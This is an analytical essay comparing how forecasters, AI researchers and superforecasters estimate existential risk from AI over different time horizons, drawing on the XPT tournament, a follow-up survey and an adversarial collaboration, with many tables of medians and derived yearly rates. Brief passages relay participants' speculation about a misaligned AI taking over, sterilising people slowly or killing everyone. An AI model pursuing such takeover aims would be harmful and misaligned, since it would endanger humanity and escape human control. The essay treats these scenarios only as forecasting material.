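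AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". They had apparently still not appeared in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. A small gap between answers to the two wordings may be even harder to interpret in the new results than before. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If researchers' expectations have moved in the same way, nearly all of the danger they foresee should now fall within a century, and careful respondents should give almost the same answer to both questions.

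The language models were asked only the question with no period. They would be convenient for testing the effect of the time horizon, because a model's earlier answers don't carry over into a new conversation. An investigator could ask the same model about ten years, forty years and a century in separate conversations and compare the answers.

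## A forecasting tournament that asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the same risks by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, whereas AI Impacts gave each AI researcher at most one time horizon, a century, for its question about extinction. When the XPT took place, 2030 was only about eight years away, so anyone who tied the danger to AGI and thought AGI unlikely by then had to give a much lower figure for 2030 than for the later dates.

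### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round. She also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80.)

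The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them with teammates and then revised them. Each team summarised its main arguments in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored well if those predictions were close to the actual forecasts. This gave participants no direct reason to make their own forecasts for the three dates consistent with each other.

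In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts from the final stage. The elasticities are derived from the published medians, but neither Hadshar nor the institute calculated them. They assume windows of 8, 28 and 78 years, ignoring the last two months of 2022.

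| Risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Elasticity, 2030 to 2050 | Elasticity, 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
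| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe from non-human causes | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
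| Catastrophe from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Extinction from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Both groups' forecasts imply a much higher average yearly risk of AI catastrophe after 2030 than before it. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The 2100 figure is more than twenty times the roughly 0.1% they would have reached if the yearly risk had stayed constant. AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, compared with 3.4% at a constant yearly risk.

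Average yearly rates show when each group expected the danger.

| Average chance per year | To end of 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
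| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, superforecasters | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

For superforecasters, the yearly rate of AI catastrophe rises almost thirtyfold after 2030 and then falls by about a fifth after 2050. For AI experts, it rises more than fivefold and then falls by about a third. An elasticity close to 1 after 2050 means that the average yearly rate after 2050 is about the same as the average over the whole period before it, which includes eight years with very little risk, so it doesn't imply that forecasters expected a constant hazard.

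The exception is the superforecasters' estimate of human extinction caused by AI, in which the yearly risk keeps rising and is almost five times as high after 2050 as between 2030 and 2050.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear weapons

Steep growth in the AI estimates would be less meaningful if participants had given much larger numbers for later dates on every risk. We can check this with the tournament's question about non-human causes, which excluded natural diseases and so left dangers such as asteroids and large volcanic eruptions. There is little reason to expect these to be more likely in 2080 than in 2025.

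Superforecasters' median probability of extinction from these causes is 3.5 times as high by 2050 as by 2030, and the forecast window is also 3.5 times as long. From 2050 to 2100, the probability grows by a factor of 3.1 and the window by a factor of 2.8. Both increases are close to what a constant yearly risk would imply, even though the probabilities are a few in a million.

The forecasts for nuclear catastrophe come close to the same pattern. The superforecasters' median was 0.5% by 2030. A constant hazard would raise that to 1.7% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, and their medians for those dates were 1.83% and 4%. One team quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute described two camps. One spread the probability of nuclear use evenly over time. The other thought the period before the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous because of the war in Ukraine and tension between China and the United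 States.

The results also suggest that superforecasters did not simply add a fixed amount for a later date, as people seemed to do for a larger quantity in the experiments on payments. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' medians rise by 2.2 percentage points for nuclear catastrophe, 1.4 for AI catastrophe and 0.035 for catastrophe from non-human causes.

Part of the pattern could still come from forecasters multiplying their 2050 answers by about three, without thinking about AI, because the window to 2100 is about three times as long. That would give an elasticity close to 1, which matches both groups' answers for AI catastrophe after 2050. Such scaling can't explain the growth from 2030 to 2050, when the window became 3.5 times as long but the superforecasters' median became 73 times as high.

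The institute also surveyed 478 college graduates who hadn't taken part in the tournament, and they gave very different answers on nuclear risk. Their median estimates for nuclear extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For nuclear catastrophe they were 4%, 6% and 10%, whereas a constant hazard that gave 4% by 2030 would give 13% by 2050 and 33% by 2100. The public's figures for 2030 are so much higher than the experts' that they may be the source of this mismatch. Someone who treats 1% as the smallest number worth writing down will give it for 2030 whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and then has little reason to change it for 2050.

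The public's answers to some other questions did change with the date. Their median estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people rose from 2% by 2024 to 7% by 2030, almost in proportion to the time. For extinction caused by AI, their medians were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Their median for nuclear extinction didn't change between 2030 and 2050, so the thousandfold rise for AI over the same period suggests that many people regarded AI as a danger that hadn't arrived yet.

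### Do the forecasts follow the expected date of AGI?

If forecasters thought AI would become dangerous when AGI arrived, their risk forecasts should grow at about the same rate as their AGI forecasts. The tournament asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by each of the three dates. Hadshar reports the medians, which come from about 30 superforecasters and only 5 AI experts. Dividing the risk by the probability of AGI roughly shows how dangerous each group thought AGI would be.

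| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI catastrophe divided by AGI | 1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| AI extinction divided by AGI | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.51% |
| AI experts, AGI | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| AI catastrophe divided by AGI | 3.9% | 11% | 14% |
| AI extinction divided by AGI | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

If the chance of catastrophe were fixed and catastrophe followed AGI without delay, division would give the same figure for all three dates. The superforecasters' AI catastrophe forecasts give fairly similar figures for 2050 and 2100, but a much lower one for 2030, as we should expect if a catastrophe takes a few years to follow AGI.

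The same delay would explain why extinction forecasts rise later than catastrophe forecasts. According to Hadshar, participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. Someone persuaded by this might think a very capable AI could kill a tenth of humanity soon after it appears but would need decades to kill everyone.

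The teams' written arguments support the connection with AGI. Hadshar describes a core dispute over whether anyone would develop sufficiently advanced AI in the relevant period. One team argued that the forecast should be lower because a catastrophe of this size would probably require AGI, and many experts doubted that current methods could produce it. So at least some participants were doing something like the calculation in the table.

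AI experts expected AGI earlier than superforecasters did, so their forecasts of catastrophe should level off sooner, and they do. Between 2050 and 2100, the AI experts' median for catastrophe grows by a factor of 2.4 and the superforecasters' by 2.9. But the experts' probability of AGI grows only by a factor of 1.9, so their risk forecasts rise faster than their AGI timeline implies, though more slowly than if they had scaled the risk in proportion to the length of the window.

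The comparison has a serious weakness because participants' AGI dates depended heavily on the question. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median had been a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The AI experts' medians were 20% by 2070 in the survey and 46% by 2050 in the tournament. The survey's definition may be more demanding, and more people answered the survey question. But anyone judging the risk forecasts by the survey's later AGI dates would conclude that they put too much of the danger before 2050.

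The same survey asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts for AI extinction. The median rises from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% in the survey for superforecasters, and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. This looks like direct evidence that both groups linked the danger to AGI.

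The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, doesn't mention AI as the cause of the extinction, which weakens the evidence. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute the median expert in the various fields had put it at 6%. Participants who took the follow-up question literally may have given roughly their earlier estimate for all causes, in which case assuming AGI made little difference to their answers.

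### Other reasons for steep growth

Expected AGI dates can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts of nuclear extinction also rise much faster than the length of the time window. Superforecasters' median for nuclear catastrophe grew roughly in proportion to time, but their median for nuclear *extinction* grew tenfold from 2030 to 2050 and more than sevenfold from 2050 to 2100. These medians imply that a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 would have about a 0.2% chance of causing extinction, and one by 2100 about a 1.9% chance.

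Some increase is reasonable if arsenals grow or spread to more countries, and superforecasters expected more proliferation than the experts did. A ninefold increase is harder to justify, because participants disagreed mainly about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter (a sharp cooling of the climate), and that uncertainty doesn't depend much on the date.

People who work with very small probabilities may raise them by moving the decimal point. The superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction, for example, goes from 0.001% to 0.01%. If people adjust by factors of ten, their forecasts will grow quickly whenever they start from a very small number, whatever the danger. This is a guess, and the forecasts for natural disasters are evidence against it, since they start even lower and grow only in proportion to time. It could also explain only part of a 300-fold rise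 in the forecasts for AI extinction.

The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Someone who forecasts 20% by 2030 could look foolish within a decade, but is unlikely to have to defend a forecast of 20% by 2100.

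That may explain some of the highest individual forecasts. It doesn't explain the medians very well, because the superforecasters were mostly sceptical about AI risk, yet their forecasts rose more steeply than the AI experts' did. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores were even more sceptical and had no alarming opinion to protect, but their median forecast for AI catastrophe still rose from 0.001% by 2030 to 0.46% by 2050 and 1.82% by 2100.

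The question's background information included earlier estimates of AI risk, which may also have affected the answers. Several were 5%, including one for 2070 by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and one was 10%, Ord's estimate for the century to 2120. One participant suspected that others had treated these figures as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to go above them. Because the published estimates covered long periods, they would have influenced answers for 2100 more than answers for 2030, for which participants had little to guide them except their own reasoning.

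### What the medians hide

A median can rise with the time horizon even if many individual forecasters contradict themselves. Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 10% and 20% for a catastrophe by 2030, and the same five, in the same order, give 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% by 2050. The median rises from 0.5% to 3%, which looks sensible, but the last two forecasters gave a lower probability for 2050 than for 2030, which is inconsistent because any catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

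One participant in the tournament complained afterwards about "a shocking number of really dumb answers", including probabilities that were higher for 2030 than for 2050, and didn't know whether the organisers had excluded them. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how common such answers were. The organisers have published the raw forecasts, so anyone can count the contradictions among forecasts for the same risk. The count would be especially informative because participants saw all the dates in one question and had months to correct mistakes, which should have made consistency easier.

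Individual forecasts also vary widely. In reply to a reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers said that superforecasters' first-stage answers for AI extinction by 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%. Their final median was one in a million (0.0001%). With about ninety people answering, the 21.9% answer alone would raise the mean to about 0.24%, more than two thousand times the median.

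A table of means would show much flatter growth than a table of medians, because a few very high answers inflate the mean for 2030 far more than the mean for 2100. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) converted all participants' answers on AI extinction by 2100 into yearly risks over 78 years. After he left out answers of zero, the mean yearly risk was about nine times the median. Medians describe the typical participant better, but the median participant for 2030 need not be the median participant for 2100, so the elasticities in the table are not any one person's view.

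Grilo found that 7 of 163 participants, including 6 superforecasters, put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. If they were consistent, they also gave zero for 2030 and 2050, so their estimates did not grow with the time horizon. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low". Among the other participants, the yearly risk at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the risk at the 5th, compared with about 5,800 times for nuclear extinction.

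AI experts disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100. Their highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2030 was roughly ten billion times the lowest. For 2100, apart from two outliers, their estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Superforecasters also disagreed more about AI extinction by 2030 than by 2100, while the public's estimates varied about equally for all three dates.

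The gap between AI experts and superforecasters narrows at longer time horizons. The experts' median probability of AI extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. We should expect this if forecasters disagree mainly about when AGI will come, since that matters much more for 2030 than for 2100.

The gap between experts and superforecasters widens in percentage points, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Whether they disagree more about the long run depends on the measure, so a claim that they do needs to specify which one it uses.

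The participants were also unusual. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been more open than most to strange ideas. One participant recalled that one forecast about pandemics took about ninety minutes. Someone who spends that long on a question with three dates will probably pay more attention to the dates than someone who answers a pollster in a few seconds.

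### What the first outcomes showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores forecasts on the 38 questions with known outcomes, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

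If participants tied the danger to AGI, these errors affected how much their risk forecasts rose with the horizon. A superforecaster who now thinks AI is advancing faster than she expected should move some of the AI risk from the second half of the century to the first, but leave her asteroid forecasts unchanged. Her AI forecast for 2050 should rise by a larger percentage than her forecast for 2100, so the growth between them should shrink.

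The scores can't show how fast probabilities should grow with time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives every such event a very low probability will look accurate, whether or not she should have given higher probabilities for later dates. The scores better support using medians, because the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

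Questions about 2030 will help a little more. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, that will be consistent with both the superforecasters' 0.01% and the AI experts' 0.35%. The question of whether Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 should be more useful, because the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 9%. It also tests an assumption behind the fast growth in both groups' risk forecasts after 2030, that AGI is unlikely before then.

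The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a new panel about AGI, this time defined as AI that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical work in every sector, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median date of 2047.

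In 2022, the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost triple their probability of one by 2050. If they now put more than half of their chance of AGI this century before 2050, and still think AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, their probability by 2100 should be a little less than double their probability by 2050.

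## Estimates for the next two centuries, a thousand years and ever

The tournament's last date was 2100, so its forecasts can't show whether people expect the danger from AI to end around then or continue. In the follow-up survey, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. They also asked the question with transformative AI in place of AGI, defining it as AI that raises world output in some year more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

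Hadshar reports the medians. The last column, calculated from her figures, gives the chance of extinction between 2100 and 2200 if humanity survives to 2100.

| Assumption | Group | By 2100 | By 2200 | Between 2100 and 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 78 superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |
| AGI by 2070 | 23 experts | 6% | 7% | 1.1% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 78 superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |
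| Transformative AI by 2070 | 23 experts | 3% | 5% | 2.1% |

### Lasting danger or a dangerous arrival

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction triples from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200. If AGI arrived in 2050 and were equally dangerous every year after that, the risk would grow by the same amount, because the time exposed to it would increase from 50 years to 150. So they seem to think of AGI as a hazard that persists, or as one that could take a very long time to kill everyone.

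On the same assumptions, the experts' 6% by 2100 should become 17% by 2200, but their median for 2200 was 7%. They put six sevenths of the risk before 2100, so they may think that little risk remains once the world has survived its first decades with AGI. Their answers for transformative AI fit this view less well, because they put two fifths of that risk after 2100. But each median is the middle of only 23 answers, so one or two people could have moved any of these figures by a percentage point.

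Because the question doesn't name AI as the cause, the superforecasters may have been thinking partly of nuclear war or pandemics. At a constant yearly risk, their 1% estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 would grow to 2.3% by 2200, even if AGI played no special role. Their 3% is therefore weak evidence that they expect a lasting danger from AI in particular.

The open wording makes the experts' result more surprising, because their answers leave only about a 1% chance of extinction from *any* cause in the twenty-second century. Someone who believes this must think that a world that survives AGI will be fairly safe from everything else too, but the experts may not have given that century much thought.

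The organisers didn't define extinction in this survey, so some respondents may have included a collapse that left more survivors than the tournament's limit of 5,000. The superforecasters' 3% risk also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave that only a 13% chance, so it adds about 0.4 percentage points to their overall risk by 2200. The rest of their overall risk would depend on how dangerous they think AGI would be if it came later, which the organisers didn't ask.

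### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the same institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were researchers in AI safety and others who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

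The sceptics and the concerned group argued mainly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously that spring.

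At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of six harms. The first three were human extinction by different routes: people misusing AI, an AI intending it, or an accident. The fourth was the population falling below half its 2023 level. The last two were wellbeing in the median country falling below 4 out of 10, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI itself. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these harms would happen within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

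### The longer period or the broader harm?

The 30% estimate covers a thousand years rather than 77, and it includes a broader list of harms than the 0.12% estimate. We can separate the effects of these two changes because Rosenberg and colleagues also report forecasts for the broader list by 2100.

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
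| Any of the six harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six harms by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The sceptics' figure is 250 times as high in the last row as in the first. The broader list raises it 63-fold, and the extra nine centuries raise it only fourfold. The broader list also accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' figures, although it widens the gap in percentage points. Only the longer period narrows that gap.

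80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, from the tournament, two lines above the sceptics' 30% for "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. The forecasts don't support reading these figures together as evidence that sceptics think extinction is unlikely this century but quite likely in the end. The sceptics' medians for the six separate harms by 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which the two kinds of low wellbeing make up 6.5 points and the three kinds of extinction less than 0.1 points in total. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two thirds of the corresponding sum.

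For the period after 2100, Rosenberg and colleagues asked only about the six harms combined, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' 30% is for extinction. The two groups may largely agree on how likely AI is to cause one of these harms in the next thousand years, but expect quite different harms.

Some narrowing is also likely because the organisers chose groups whose views on extinction by 2100 were far apart. Groups picked for an extreme difference on one question usually differ less on others, even if nobody pays attention to the length of the period.

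### When each group expects the harm

With the list of harms fixed, the forecasts for separate periods show when each group expects trouble. The last two rows convert the medians into an average chance per year, treating each forecast as the chance that the first of these harms comes in that period. (Rosenberg and colleagues don't make this conversion.)

| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None by 3023 |
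|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |
| Concerned, median | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Sceptics, chance per year | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.03% | |
| Concerned, chance per year | 0.56% | 0.05% | 0.002% | |

The concerned group's estimate of yearly risk falls by a factor of about twelve after 2100 and is almost zero after 2200. Their horizon elasticity between 2100 and 3023 is only 0.05, but this hardly suggests that they ignored the period, since they answered separately for each part of it and gave very different yearly risks.

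The sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group does, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, but their yearly risk still rises by about a third after 2100 and then falls by three quarters. They think the twenty-second century is much more dangerous than the concerned group does. Similarly, in the follow-up survey, superforecasters' answers implied a higher risk for that century than experts' answers did when both assumed AGI. The two results aren't independent, because all the sceptics had taken part in the tournament.

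The sceptics' medians add up to 110%, which is possible because medians of separate questions don't have to add up to 100% and a fall in wellbeing could happen in more than one period. The sceptics' 30% comes from subtracting their median for "none" from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives about 40% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, which leaves almost no gap between the groups.

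### Slow change or a short crisis

The groups agreed that AI would probably become very capable this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said "never".

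The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even very capable AI might still need people for many important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic thought there was a 20% chance that this would be the outcome in 2100. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his estimate would be substantially different for the twenty-second century or later. He expected AGI to take longer to arrive than experts think and then to take time to become misaligned, after which "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans".

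Another sceptic, Blake, saw no reason why an AI that could live forever would hurry to finish off humanity within a human lifespan, when it could sterilise people slowly. The moderator suggested that it might hurry because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and because people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival to it. Blake thought an AI obsessed with resources was unlikely. If Blake is right about the pace, a question that ends in 2100 could miss most of the extinction risk even if AGI arrives soon.

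The concerned group expected events to move faster. They thought AGI would speed up AI research and wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computers and people. But one of them lowered an estimate for 2100 from 65% to 55%, partly because an AI might take over and leave people alive for a while, for instance until it had used up the Earth's resources.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that part of the dispute is about when AI will become far more capable than people in every relevant domain. The forecasts of economic growth support this conclusion. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%, and their highest forecast was below the concerned group's lowest.

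Timing doesn't explain the whole dispute, though, because both groups expected very capable AI by 2100 and the sceptics still put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at about one in a thousand. They doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, and they expected society to respond well to warning signs. 80,000 Hours also says they believed the world is generally resilient.

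The dates 2045 and 2450 are hard to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asks whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AI. The sceptics' forecasts also suggest that they didn't tie the harms to displacement, because they put nearly 20 percentage points of risk before 2200, some 250 years before their median date for displacement. This makes sense if they were thinking mainly of governments using AI to make people miserable, which wouldn't require AI to take control.

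### Can a forecast for a thousand years mean anything?

The 30% estimate over a thousand years could simply mean that participants don't know. Rosenberg and colleagues give some support for this, writing that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such periods, and that participants often called their own forecasts extremely speculative.

Some sceptics had raised their estimates even for 2100 because it was so far away. One had given 0.2% for existential catastrophe, but got a figure about a hundred times lower when working through the steps that would have to happen first. This forecaster admitted to "hedging up", partly because 2100 was too far away to have any idea what would happen, and partly out of dislike for forecasting 0%. Another raised an estimate from 0.05% to 0.07%, remarking that 77 years is a very long time. If people add a little for every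 distant date, they will give a much larger number for 3023, whatever they think about AI.

The objection is weaker against the concerned group, which put only a 1% chance on a catastrophe in the 823 years after 2200. People who were only expressing ignorance about the distant future would have given a higher number. Such a confident forecast needs a reason to expect lasting safety, such as the belief that by 2200 AI will either have caused a catastrophe or have become safe.

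The sceptics' answers are compatible with the objection but don't establish it. If they had assumed that the yearly risk would stay at its pre-2100 level, their estimate for 3023 should have been 64%. Their lower figure could mean that they expect the danger to fade, that they aren't sure it exists, or that they added a modest amount for a period too long to think about. If the organisers had also asked about asteroids over a thousand years, they could have checked whether the sceptics' estimates for a steady danger grew as they should.

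Uncertainty is still a legitimate reason to give a high probability. A person who has no idea whether AI will go badly over a thousand years shouldn't say 0.1%. But an answer based only on uncertainty doesn't show which centuries are dangerous, and the difference between such an answer of 30% and one of 40% means very little.

### From a thousand years to ever

Neither group gave a probability for all time, and the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' question, which set no time limit, may not have been thinking that far ahead. If the yearly risks implied by the thousand-year forecasts for 2200 to 3023 continued, a world that reached 3023 without any of the six harms would have about an 18% chance of suffering one in the next ten thousand years at the concerned group's rate, and about a 97% chance at the sceptics' rate.

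The sceptics might well reject that figure, because their estimate of the yearly risk was already falling after 2200 and they may expect it to keep falling. If it doesn't, they should be the most worried about AI *ever* causing a catastrophe, even though they were the least worried about one by 2100.

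## Published estimates and opinion polls sorted by their time horizon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was then about four years away. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. But in a post quoted by Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

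Other well-known estimates have no time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that influential people have echoed Hubinger's position for years, and lists their figures: 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". We can't tell whether the four men agree without knowing what periods these figures cover. Newspapers had reported Hinton's range in December 2024 as an estimate for the next thirty years. If he meant that and thought every year equally dangerous, the lower end of his range would be about 3.5% for a decade, roughly a third of Hubinger's minimum.

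Scholars also disagree about what period p(doom) covers when none is stated. Growiec and Prettner write that it typically refers to extinction within the 21st century. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity, with no end date. Someone quoting an estimate meant for all time can therefore misreport it as an estimate for the period up to 2100.

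### The figures in order

The table sorts published estimates, some of them from groups, by time horizon. Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In May 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Metaculus figure is from October 2025 and is for a question by lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*.

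Group figures are medians. The yearly rates follow from the published numbers, but the sources don't calculate them.

| Who and when | Outcome | Window | Estimate | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% | over 1% |
| Future Fund, 2022 (converted) | Extinction or lasting loss of potential | to 2070 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | to 2070 | 5% | 0.1% |
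| Safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 50 years | 5% | 0.1% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | to 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | to 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | to 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | to 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
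| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction | to 2100 | 5% | 0.06% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | none given | 5% | |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | any time | 10% | |
| People working on AI risk, 2021 | Future drastically worse | none given | 20% and 30% | |

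The estimates that specify a date don't rise as the time horizon gets longer. The three estimates for about fifty years are all between 5% and 6%, and the median of the seven for longer periods is 5%. The estimate for a single decade is higher than nearly all of these.

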